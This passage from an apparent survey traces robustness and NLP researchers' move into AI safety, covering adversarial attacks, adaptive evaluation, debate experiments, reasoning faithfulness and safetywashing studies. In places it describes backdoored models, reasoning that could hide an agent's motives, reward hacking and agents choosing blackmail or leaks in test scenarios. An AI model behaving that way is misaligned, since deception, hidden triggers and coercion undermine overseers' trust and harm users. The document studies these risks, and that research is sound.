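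maximize *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*), where |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why tiny changes can be enough. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker moves every pixel by *ε* in whichever direction lowers the total. With *n* pixels and weights of average size *m*, the total falls by

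*ε* × *m* × *n*

It therefore falls further in a larger image, even though no single pixel changes more.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the classifier's weights have an average size of 0.02. The classifier labels an image "cat" if the weighted sum of its pixels is above zero, and a photograph of a cat scores 0.5. The attacker changes each pixel by 0.004, about the smallest step an ordinary digital image can record, in whichever direction lowers the sum. The sum falls by 0.004 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 0.8, to −0.3, and the classifier no longer labels the photograph "cat".

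Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If all the weights were equally large, random changes would typically move the total by about 0.008, a hundredth as much. A model can therefore do well on noisy photographs and still fail against an attacker.

Neural networks are more complicated, but a similar one-step attack works on them. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a network that read handwritten digits. Their *ε* was much larger but still left the digits readable, and the network got 89.4% of them wrong. After they trained the network on both ordinary and attacked digits, it got 17.9% of the attacked ones wrong.

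Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this kind of training into a general goal:

minimize over *θ* the average of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

The inner part finds the worst allowed change to each image, and the outer part adjusts the model to do as well as possible on the changed images. The researchers' best model for small color photographs classified 46% of them correctly under their strongest attack. They published the code and invited others to break their models.

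### Testing a defense against someone who knows it

A static evaluation runs a fixed set of existing attacks against a defense, while an adaptive evaluation adds an attack designed for that defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is complete, with knowledge of how the defense works, and restricted only by the agreed limits, such as the perturbation bound *ε*.

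Suppose a defense blurs every image before it reaches the classifier. A standard attack may fail because the blur removes the changes it made to the image. An attacker who knows about the blur can search for changes that survive it. A static test, which uses only the standard attack, would show a large gain in security even though the defense stops only attackers who don't know about it.

The same paper recommends choosing the most effective attack separately for each image. Suppose one attack fools a model on 60 of 100 images, another fools it on 50, and at least one of the two works on 90. Reporting only the stronger attack would put the model's accuracy at 40%, although someone who can try both would reduce it to 10%.

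Researchers who knew these rules still overestimated their defenses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the inventors had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be designed for each defense.

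Peer reviewers did not reliably catch the mistakes either. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines a defense called Sabre, the second in two years that a leading security conference had accepted despite clear signs of a flawed evaluation. One to three bugs had hidden each defense's weakness, and correcting one to three lines of code exposed it. The paper asks how the field can judge defenses for complex products if reviewers can't tell 90% robustness from none on the simplest images.

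More recent assessments are nearly as critical. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) says evaluations are often too flawed to trust and introduces a public ranking of attacks so that testers can choose strong ones. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a decade of steady progress on standard tests, but also a repeated cycle in which researchers announce a robust defense and a better attack breaks it. It attributes this cycle to the way researchers evaluate defenses and offers software that tests defenses automatically.

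The finding about the thirteen defenses suggests that automated testing is not enough. Testing software could usefully catch careless errors, including some that reviewers missed, but a defense that passes has withstood only the attacks in the software. It still has to be tested by a person who has studied it and wants to break it. Safety teams at AI companies need such people too, and robustness researchers have had years of practice breaking defenses.

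### Robustness in a safety agenda

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses, gives three common reasons for this research. Attackers may try to make a deployed system misbehave, researchers may want to know how an algorithm performs in the worst case, and adversarial examples show how far machines still are from human abilities. The first two reasons could easily apply to very powerful AI, but none of the three depends on such AI.

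Two years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* made robustness, or withstanding hazards, one of four problems for safety research. The other three were monitoring, or noticing hazards; alignment, or steering systems toward the right goals; and reducing dangers in the surroundings where people use AI, such as insecure computers. Hendrycks wrote the paper with colleagues including Carlini, then at Google, and John Schulman, then at OpenAI.

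The robustness part covered much more than small changes to images. It included rare events such as the stock market crash of May 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and wiped out about a trillion dollars of value within minutes. It also covered attackers who try to get a malicious program past a detector. They have no reason to make the program look almost identical to a harmless one, so the limit *ε* has no obvious meaning there.

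Hendrycks and colleagues returned to robustness when discussing alignment, because a system in training can exploit errors in whatever scores it. In one boat-racing game, an AI system scored highly by going the wrong way, catching fire and crashing into other boats. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended regularly searching learned scoring systems for such loopholes.

The roadmap gave robustness researchers a new stated purpose and some new topics. They already used most of the methods it recommended, including harder benchmarks, training on attacked examples and mathematical proofs that no allowed attack will succeed. It also suggested planting hidden flaws in a model and checking whether detectors find them. The 2024 experiment with a model that wrote insecure code when told it was one year and secure code when told it was another had this design, though the roadmap may not have inspired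 it.

### When the target became a language model

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness researchers made slow progress even with small changes to images, and that the problems they took on with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate. The group included Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had worked together on the study of thirteen defenses.

| | Image classifier | Language model |
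|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | A wrong label | A "harmful" answer, which has no formal definition |
| What the attacker may do | Change each pixel by up to *ε* | Write almost anything, and in some studies retrain the model |
| Finding a strong attack | Follow the loss mathematically | Often depends on human ingenuity |
| Scoring the result | Count the wrong labels | Often ask another language model |

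For image classifiers, it makes sense to limit how much an attacker can change the image, because a large change can alter the correct answer. If someone replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the model should answer "dog". But a company may want its chatbot never to explain how to build a bomb, whatever the user writes, so it makes no sense to limit the attacker's wording. Without a limit, two research groups may test their defenses against very different attackers, which makes the defenses hard to compare.

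The mathematics is also less useful for text, because an attacker can't change a word slightly, as they can a pixel, and see how the loss responds. Rando and colleagues write that people still found better attacks than automated methods did, but they rely on results from 2024, so this may no longer be true.

Some language models used to judge attacks count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is useless to an attacker. If a defense contains a filter that resembles the judge, both will tend to miss the same dangerous answers, and the defense can get a nearly perfect score without being effective. A model that refuses every request would also look safe, so researchers have to measure its usefulness. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which can make an experiment impossible to repeat.

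The problem that researchers call "unlearning" has changed a lot. It originally meant removing one example from a model's training, so that the model would be indistinguishable from one that had never seen the example, and researchers found exact solutions. With language models, they now want to remove whole subjects, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology. That knowledge may come from many documents, and training a second model without them for comparison is very expensive.

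Rando and colleagues take several objections seriously. One is that the work on images was only a toy problem, and researchers are finally working on real security. Another is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be generally true, but reply that a model can improve against ordinary attacks and remain almost as vulnerable to the strongest one. They add that most models still gave harmful answers under attack.

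They recommend that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real weakness or to advance scientific understanding. An attack on a widely used chatbot can be worth reporting even if nobody can define harm precisely. For scientific work, they prefer small, well-defined problems such as the older pixel problem. This is compatible with the 2021 roadmap's warning against relying too heavily on that problem, but the emphasis had moved back toward simple problems after researchers tried complicated ones.

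### Questions that hurried readers get wrong

Language researchers brought the practice of paying some people to write test questions and others to check them. Bowman's group at NYU had used this practice for years before its members turned to alignment. One of the group's later datasets, QuALITY, became a standard resource for scalable oversight research.

Pang, Parrish and colleagues built *QuALITY* (2021) to test whether models could understand a long text as a whole. They hired 22 writers, most with degrees or experience in literature or teaching, to read stories and articles of up to about 6,000 words and write multiple-choice questions about them.

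Two groups of people then answered each question. Members of the first had 45 seconds, enough to skim or search for a keyword but not to read the text, while members of the second had no time limit. If most of the timed readers got a question wrong and the untimed readers agreed on the right answer, the question counted as hard and its writer earned a bonus. The dataset has 6,737 questions, half of them hard, and cost $9.10 per question, or about $61,000 in all.

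People correctly answered 93.5% of a sample of questions from Pang and colleagues' dataset, compared with 55.4% for the best model. Pang's team hoped the dataset would help with tasks such as summarizing news and gave no safety purpose for it. But it contained thousands of questions that someone who had read the text could answer and someone who hadn't usually could not. Researchers studying scalable oversight need this gap in knowledge between a supervisor and a better-informed system.

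In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used QuALITY to study debate. Two debaters who had read a story argued for different answers to a hard question about it, one right and one wrong. A judge who had not read the story questioned them and chose an answer. The debaters could show the judge short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine.

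The judge's score was

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. At 80%, one more round is worth its cost only if it raises the probability to about 83%. Without this penalty, a judge could keep going until the debaters had quoted most of the story.

Judges chose correctly in 84% of the debates. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, they talked to one person, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, and they were right in 74% of cases. The result is encouraging, but the experiment involved only 19 people, 12 of them from the university's debating team, and the researchers added consultancy partway through.

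### From oversight dataset to capability score

GPQA, a dataset of 448 questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry, was meant to aid oversight research from the beginning. *Safetywashing* (2024) quotes the GPQA team's hope that the dataset would allow "realistic scalable oversight experiments". Bowman and four others who worked on the debate study helped to make GPQA, as did Richard Pang, who had led the work on QuALITY.

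The questions had to be difficult even for someone with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% right, compared with 25% expected by chance, after spending more than half an hour on average with web access. People with or pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after excluding questions on which they later recognized a clear mistake of their own. GPT-4 scored 39%.

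That gap between specialists and GPT-4 made GPQA attractive to companies that wanted to show how capable their models were. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, which ranks 138 model versions, describes the dataset as a common measure of general question answering. It uses the 198 questions in "Diamond", a subset that specialists agreed on and most non-specialists got wrong. The best score was 95.45% in September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a later model, GPT-6 Astra, at 96.3%.

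Rankings often compare such scores with the specialists' 65%, which overstates the models' lead. The 65% comes from a larger set of 546 questions, whereas Diamond leaves out those on which the specialists disagreed. On Diamond, specialists scored about 81%. Even so, the models clearly score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* credits GPQA with "remarkable staying power" but calls it saturated, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it among old tests.

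The high scores also make the dataset less useful for its original purpose of testing oversight methods. A model that scores 96.3% gets about seven of the 198 questions wrong, so someone who knows no science can accept its answers and almost always be right. That leaves little for an oversight method to improve. Researchers can still tell a model to argue for wrong answers, but a model following instructions to mislead may behave differently from one that is mistaken or has its own reasons to deceive.

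GPQA's stated purpose was oversight, but most people have used it for something else. QuALITY was later used in safety research, though it had no safety purpose when it was published. Both cases are a reason not to infer the purpose of a piece of research from how people later used it.

### Simple baselines

A baseline is a simpler method that a new one has to beat. Bowman recalled in his interview with Potts that early neural networks on SNLI, his first benchmark, did only about as well as a carefully built model that counted combinations of words. Without that older model in the comparison, readers might have assumed that the neural networks were already better. Neural networks did overtake it within months.

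Baselines can also show whether a dataset has a fault. Pang and colleagues tested the QuALITY dataset with a method that always chose the answer sharing the most words with the text. It got 26.6% right, compared with 25% for guessing, so a model couldn't do well just by matching words.

Choosing a baseline turned out to be one of the hardest parts of research on debate. Safety researchers proposed having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and first tried this in 2018 on image classification. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, a deliberately bad case in which a single expert misleads the judge half the time.

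*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) replaced the human judges with weak language models. Debate beat consultancy again, but the paper warns that consultancy was probably too easy to beat. The experimenters had consultants argue for the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time. A real AI assistant might be right 75% of the time, and a judge who always believed it would do much better.

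Other researchers built stronger baselines. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), one baseline has two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, and the judge reads both. Any advantage debate has over this baseline must come from the debaters' chance to answer each other. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reviews these experiments, notes that this was the strongest baseline in the study.

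Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, made the comparison between debate and consultancy even fairer. One model solves a programming problem or visual puzzle and argues for its own answer. In debate, a critic says whether it agrees. Consultancy has no critic, but the first model never has to defend an answer it would reject. In both, a weaker model then judges whether the answer is right.

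Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models the researchers tested and made no detectable difference in the other two. Where it helped, the gain was 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. As the researchers acknowledge, five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement.

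The evidence for debate has become weaker but more informative since 2023. Debate's ten-point advantage over a misleading consultant was a reason to keep studying it. Later baselines show when debate might be worth using and suggest that a single criticism may work as well as debate.

### Faithful explanations

NLP researchers distinguish a faithful explanation, which accurately describes how a model reached its answer, from a plausible one, which people find convincing. For example, a model might choose an answer about a story because the answer repeats several of the story's words, then explain the choice by describing the main character's motives. That explanation may be a good account of why the answer is right, but it is unfaithful because the model based its choice on the repeated words.

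Researchers can test an explanation by removing the supposed cause. If a tool highlights three words as the reason for a model's answer, they can delete those words and run the model again. An unchanged answer is evidence against the explanation, though not proof, because the rest of the sentence may contain the same information. Activation patching applies similar reasoning to a model's internal parts.

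Language models complicated the problem by writing their own explanations. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that these were often fluent but entirely made up, and that a model gave a different one when asked again. They suggested looking for inconsistencies, since at least one of two contradictory explanations of the same answer must be wrong. This method would miss a false explanation that a model repeated every time. In 2023, Michael and colleagues still listed misleading explanations among the known faults of systems like GPT-4.

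Newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs of bad intentions. To check whether the reasoning reveals what influenced an answer, researchers can add a hint to a question, such as a note that a professor prefers answer B, and see whether the model changes its answer and mentions the hint. If the hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those, a reader could not detect the hint's influence in the other 30. Like a static test of a defense, this method covers only the influences the researcher thought to try.

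A model's reasoning can be informative without being faithful. The 2026 paper *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* uses GPQA Diamond partly because the structure of a model's written reasoning there strongly predicts whether the answer is correct. This could help someone decide which answers to double-check. But a confused argument might predict a wrong answer even if it omits the real cause of the mistake. A model could also write a tidy argument that hides its motive.

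Researchers still mean much the same thing by faithfulness, but they now worry that an unfaithful explanation from an AI agent could hide that the agent is working against its user. In earlier work on translation systems, the danger was that such an explanation could mislead the researchers studying the system.

### A study of research norms

If robustness researchers have spread their habits through the field, ordinary alignment papers should report a method's worst-case performance. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that they need to do so. A success rate of 99.9% would be excellent for most software, but a safety claim depends on the remaining 0.1%. The July 2026 paper includes a pilot study of ten alignment papers, which Navaie read and scored alone.

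Four of the ten reported worst-case or adversarial results. Nine seriously discussed limitations or remaining risks. Only one met the pilot's standard for transparency, and only one met its standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent check of its main claim, such as a replication or an outside audit.

The figure of four in ten depends heavily on which papers were in the pilot. All three red-teaming papers and the one robustness paper reported worst-case results, while none of the four papers on learning from human feedback or the two on mechanistic interpretability did. Replacing the two interpretability papers with robustness papers might have raised the figure to six in ten. A separate audit of eight papers also found that adversarial testing was concentrated in red-teaming work.

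Navaie considers the absence of independent checks the pilot's strongest result. Even with so few papers, the statistical upper limit on the share with such checks is about 28%. But the measure is hard to satisfy, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself. The thirteen papers whose defenses Tramèr and colleagues independently checked would still fail. It would be fairer to look for later papers that tried to reproduce or break each result.

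Navaie is extending the study to at least 30 papers and adding a second scorer. The pilot provides evidence about methods but not about the researchers' careers, and it has no comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers. Its results fit the idea that robustness researchers brought worst-case testing to AI safety and that it mostly stayed in their part of the field, but the pilot is far too small to establish this.

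### New researchers or new models

Mainstream researchers and engineers moved into AI safety just as capable language models became available to study, so a change in safety papers may be due to either. Methods that don't need a language model are the most useful for separating the two effects.

Adaptive evaluation is one of these methods. Robustness researchers had worked out its rules on image classifiers years before ChatGPT. The debate experiment with human debaters is another example. It needed long stories, questions that hurried readers get wrong, and people who were good at arguing, so someone could have run it in 2018, when safety researchers first proposed debate. A group trained in NLP, which had already built a suitable dataset for another reason, ran it five years later. When the group used GPT-4 for the debaters, debate did no better than consultancy, so the experiment's main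 finding did not come from the language model. Progress in language models was probably why the group wanted to run the experiment, though.

Language models directly changed other methods, including debate experiments. The human debates took 19 people about seven months. In the 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, every debater and judge was a language model, so the researchers could use nearly 1,100 problems and repeat the work with different pairs of models. A researcher with no background in NLP could run such a study. But because a weak model stands in for a human judge, the experiment can't show whether a person would check the critic's claims as carefully.

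Robustness researchers were already in the habit of looking for the worst case, and they could apply it to chatbots once companies made them available. Rando and colleagues describe the shift to chatbots as a change in what their field studies, and they don't suggest that its members had come to fear losing control of AI.

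## Tests of whether research changed or only its label

A researcher who moves from studying photographs to studying chatbots has changed topic, whatever the reasons. Relabeling is harder to prove, and nobody seems to have tested for it by comparing safety researchers' papers from before and after their move. Some studies address part of the question, such as how much an abstract emphasizes safety, or whether a safety test measures anything besides a model's general ability.

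### How central safety is to a paper

Silva and Oduro had a language model reread the 3,172 possible safety papers from their inclusive first reading and score how central safety was to each. A score of 1 meant safety was a side note, 2 meant it was as important as the paper's other goals, and 3 meant it was the main goal. They dropped the papers that scored 1 and kept 2,182, or 69%.

The 990 rejected papers are the obvious place to look for crude relabeling, in which someone adds a remark about safety to unrelated work, but many may have been included by mistake in the first reading. One of the researchers checked 30 ethics and safety candidates on which two models had disagreed, and judged that 18 should not have been kept. Some used "bias" in its statistical sense, and others were game theory papers that used fairness only as a motivating example.

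The centrality score is the least reliable label in the study. When Gemma, the Google model, scored a sample of the ethics and safety papers, it agreed with the original model on 85% of decisions to keep or drop a paper. That sounds high, but two models that each kept nine papers in ten at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

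Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.46, compared with 0.70 for whether an abstract mentions harm to people. Another correction for chance agreement, which works better when most papers get the same answer, gave 0.79.

The reported figures also suggest that Gemma was more lenient than the original model. A kappa of 0.46 with 85% agreement implies chance agreement of about 72%. Since the original model kept 77% of the papers, Gemma probably kept about 91%, which would have made the confirmed total for both fields nearly a fifth larger. A human reviewed 34 disputed cases and sided with the stricter original model in 29. This is reassuring, although the reviewer was one of the study's two authors and applied the same definitions as the model.

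Silva and Oduro also write that safety "became more committed as it grew". The appendix they cite doesn't report what share of possible papers was confirmed each year. It shows only that possible and confirmed papers rose in parallel as shares of all papers. If the gap between the two shares stayed constant as they rose, a growing proportion of possible papers must have been confirmed. The gap averaged 1.4 percentage points over the six years. If it was that size every year, about 34 of 130 possible papers were confirmed in 2020 and 1,282 of 1,570 in 2025, an increase from about a quarter to about four fifths.

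That would still not show that anyone became more committed. A constant gap means the number of rejected papers grew only as fast as the conferences, from about 100 to about 290. A steady rate of misread papers would produce the same pattern, since real safety papers would make up more of the candidates as their number grew.

The score also depends only on the abstract. A researcher with a method for making chatbots follow instructions more closely could rewrite the abstract around alignment, keep the same experiments and get a 3. A reader would need the researcher's earlier papers to detect this.

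### The same papers under two definitions

Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety terms from surveys of the field, some as specific as "reward hacking" and others as general as "testing" and "validation". They searched 102,329 papers for these terms and for 102 ethics terms, and 11,831 matched. In a trial on papers they had labeled by hand, the safety terms matched 91% of safety papers but also 41% of papers on other subjects. So they used Google's Gemini to filter the matches by title and abstract, keeping only papers mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442.

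Roytburg and Miller defined safety for Gemini as "ensuring advanced AI systems are robust, reliable, and behave as intended", and gave robustness and interpretability as examples. Two people checked 120 of Gemini's decisions and agreed with each other on 111. Roytburg and Miller report this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but 111 out of 120 is 92.5% raw agreement, which isn't corrected for chance as kappa is.

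Silva and Oduro used a model instead of a word list, and it had to put each paper in exactly one of four classes. It put only 27% of the 1,882 matched papers in safety, and most of the rest in reliability or general machine learning. They based this comparison on their first reading, so even fewer papers would have passed the second.

This difference reflects how broadly "safety" can be defined. It isn't evidence of bad faith, because both studies classified the same papers. Roytburg and Miller counted the roughly 583 reliability papers as AI safety, but the researchers who wrote them may never have called their work that.

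The definition of "ethics" varies much less. Silva and Oduro's model also classified 81% of the earlier study's ethics papers as ethics. At FAccT, an ethics conference, 97% of the papers from the earlier study also counted as ethics or safety under the newer rules, compared with 37% at NeurIPS. The definition therefore matters most at the conferences where mainstream entrants usually publish.

A third approach defines the field partly by its members. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) extended their earlier review with papers from 35 safety labs and individual researchers, bringing the total to 1,780 safety papers. They warn that safety and ethics researchers may use each other's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their methods. A language model put only 72 of about 3,500 safety and ethics papers in the category that would include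 such cases, and many of those 72 may be sincere. The study compared safety with ethics, so it does not show how often mainstream machine-learning researchers use safety in this way.

### Work that may always have been safety research

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue in their earlier review that much mainstream work was safety research from the beginning. AI researchers train agents in simulated worlds before letting them act in real ones, much as engineers test aircraft controls in flight simulators. Methods for proving that a neural network meets a specification come from methods for checking hardware and software. The review's examples of influential safety research include training a classifier to handle a new kind of data and retraining a model quickly.

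If they are right, a robustness researcher who first uses the word "safety" in 2024 is describing old work accurately and could have used the word a few years earlier. The argument is convincing for accidents, because a medical system that fails on blurry scans can hurt someone, and a method that prevents the failure makes the patient safer whatever its inventor called it.

The argument that nearly any gain in reliability counts as safety is less convincing for deliberate harm, because a more reliable model is also more useful to someone who wants to break into a computer network. The argument also makes relabeling almost impossible to find, because researchers could correctly call almost any work that improves reliability "safety". Separating safety from general improvement requires looking at what the research measures.

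### Safety benchmarks and general ability

*Safetywashing*, by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, tries to distinguish changes in research from changes in its label. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress. Suppose a company trains a larger model that scores higher on a truthfulness benchmark. If larger models nearly always do better on that benchmark, the company has shown little more than that its model is larger.

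Ren and colleagues first gave each model a capabilities score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks in subjects like mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that the models' average was 0 and the spread was 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. For 26 chat models, that combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

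Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the formula without ties is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

It gives 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

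Here is an invented example with five models, two capability tests and two safety tests.

| Model | Mathematics | General knowledge | Capabilities score | Avoids common misconceptions | Resists attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | −2.0 | 31% | 70% |
| B | 30% | 60% | −0.5 | 38% | 45% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 36% | 80% |
| D | 40% | 70% | 0.5 | 52% | 50% |
| E | 60% | 80% | 2.0 | 60% | 65% |

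With only two capability tests, the method gives both the same weight, 0.71. After rescaling, Model D is average (0) in mathematics and 0.71 above average in general knowledge, so its capability score is 0.71 × (0 + 0.71) = 0.5.

The models rank in the same order on the misconceptions test as on capability, except that B and C swap places. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so *ρ* is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On the attack test they add up to 22, and *ρ* is −0.1. A company could raise its misconceptions score by building a more capable model, but that would probably not help the model resist attacks.

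Five models are far too few for a real study. Two unrelated rankings of five models would have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, 45% of the time by chance.

### Which benchmarks tracked capability

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and ACT, correlate at about 0.82, and the ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Around half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations.

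| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
| Recognizing what is ethical | 0.82 |
| Language questions chosen because older models got them wrong | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 0.78 |
| Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 0.33 |
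| Resisting attacks written by people | −0.31 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The results don't divide neatly between the alignment community and mainstream entrants. Scores on two of the alignment community's central subjects, human preferences and scalable oversight, closely tracked general capability. Ren and colleagues write that many oversight methods were general improvements in question answering under a new name. Scores on attacks on chatbots, which robustness researchers brought into the field, were much more distinct from capability. Scores on the older attacks that search for tiny changes to a photograph were also more distinct, with a correlation of −0.42.

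The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of subject. Suppose one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, while another is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, because their confidence matches their accuracy. But the Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, is 0.24 for the first model and about 0.05 for the second, because it adds a penalty of *c*(1 − *c*) for a model with confidence *c*. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

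Benchmark designers can't easily prevent misuse of their tests. One test of social bias uses ambiguous questions to test for bias and clear questions to check that models understand the text. Scores on the clear questions had a 0.77 correlation with capability, but Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result.

### Why a correlated property can still matter

A property can correlate with capability and still matter for safety. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are dangerous together is safer with a right answer, even if the company achieved it only by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues accept that capability improves some safety properties. They argue that problems larger models will solve anyway need less attention from safety researchers. That is sensible advice for choosing a project, but it doesn't show that a paper on a property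 that correlates with capability is mislabeled.

The correlation may also have another cause. Newer cars are faster than old ones and have better brakes, but that doesn't mean brake engineers were working on speed. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' own summary of the paper, similarly argued that more capable models tend to be newer and that their developers may have done more safety work on them. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing models with unusual amounts of safety training.

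One of the paper's authors replied that the correlations are not causal and depend on which models and capability tests a study uses, but defended them as a practical first step in finding problems that will last. The paper also has a partial answer to the car objection. Models trained only to predict text, with no further training as chatbots, still showed a correlation of 0.70 on the misconceptions test, which chatbot safety training can't explain.

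Comparing models also provides little evidence about a method tested on a single model. If researchers take one chatbot, change only its training for honesty and find that it gives fewer false answers, they have ruled out model size as the explanation. Ren and colleagues agree that this is a better comparison but doubt that researchers will keep using it. They describe how researchers once used robustness measures that adjusted for general ability, then gradually moved to simpler ones without that adjustment.

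A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, either. Scores assigned by coin flips would also be uncorrelated with capability. The biological weapons result is negative largely by design. The test is a knowledge quiz that counts wrong answers as safer, so a model could do well by knowing very little biology.

### Later results for AI agents

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked similar questions about AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. They ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can identify unsafe behavior in records of what agents did.

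Whether R-Judge tracked capability depended on the scoring method. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe correlated at only 0.16. R-Judge's official score had a more serious flaw, because it rewards finding unsafe records but gives no direct credit for recognizing safe ones. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent.

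The study also shows that correlations across a few models can be misleading. The correlation between general knowledge and recognizing safe records was 0.85 after nine models but fell to 0.16 after 20. The correlation between recognizing safe records and refusing harmful tasks was −0.64 across seven models, suggesting a conflict between the two, but 0.02 across 18. Ren and colleagues had more models, but anyone who repeats their method with half a dozen is likely to find some strong correlations by chance.

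More capable agents did not reliably behave better. Wang and colleagues combined MMLU and GPQA into one measure of knowledge. It correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in invented scenarios, so the more knowledgeable models tended to do worse in those scenarios. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured whether agents choose harmful actions and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of chatbots.

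These results fit Ren and colleagues' cautious suggestion that benchmarks of a model's knowledge of right and wrong tend to track capability, while benchmarks of its behavior often don't. A researcher who moves from the first kind of benchmark to the second has probably changed the research itself and not only its label.

### How preference training became standard practice

Preference training (reinforcement learning from human feedback) began as safety research because many goals are hard to write as a formula, but people can often recognize good behavior they can't define. Developers now use it to make commercial chatbots more useful.

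The method suits both purposes equally well. In its usual form, the scoring model gives each answer a number *r* and predicts people's choices with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The formula does not depend on why people preferred it. The chatbot learns to be more honest if people reward honesty, and to write better code if they reward working code. Ren and colleagues present an argument that training for working code is "business alignment". People also tend to prefer more capable assistants, which helps explain the 0.79 for answers that people prefer.

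This is relabeling in reverse, because the method stayed much the same and can keep its old name, while its usual purpose changed from safety to product quality. Roytburg and Miller's list of safety terms includes "human feedback", so a paper on training a better coding assistant could match it and would be excluded only if Gemini classified its abstract as unrelated to safety. Silva and Oduro counted 398 papers on alignment training, 18% of their safety total, but don't report how many were mainly about making chatbots more useful.

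Preference training also shows how testing research by correlation can mislead. Suppose safety researchers invent a training method that makes models more honest, and every company adopts it. Later models will be both more capable and more honest, so honesty will correlate with capability. Someone who saw only the correlation might conclude that the honesty research had been capabilities research, even though it had succeeded in making models more honest.

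Ren and colleagues would welcome that outcome, because they want researchers to find training methods that make safety properties improve along with capability, then move on to other problems. Their test is therefore more useful for finding where more work is needed than for judging the purpose of past work.

### Rewards for using the word

Researchers have several reasons to describe their work as safety even if nothing else about it has changed. Ren and colleagues suggest that some papers count as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote them. They add that companies want to look responsible and that applicants want to appeal to safety funders. These explanations are plausible, but their paper doesn't measure any of them.

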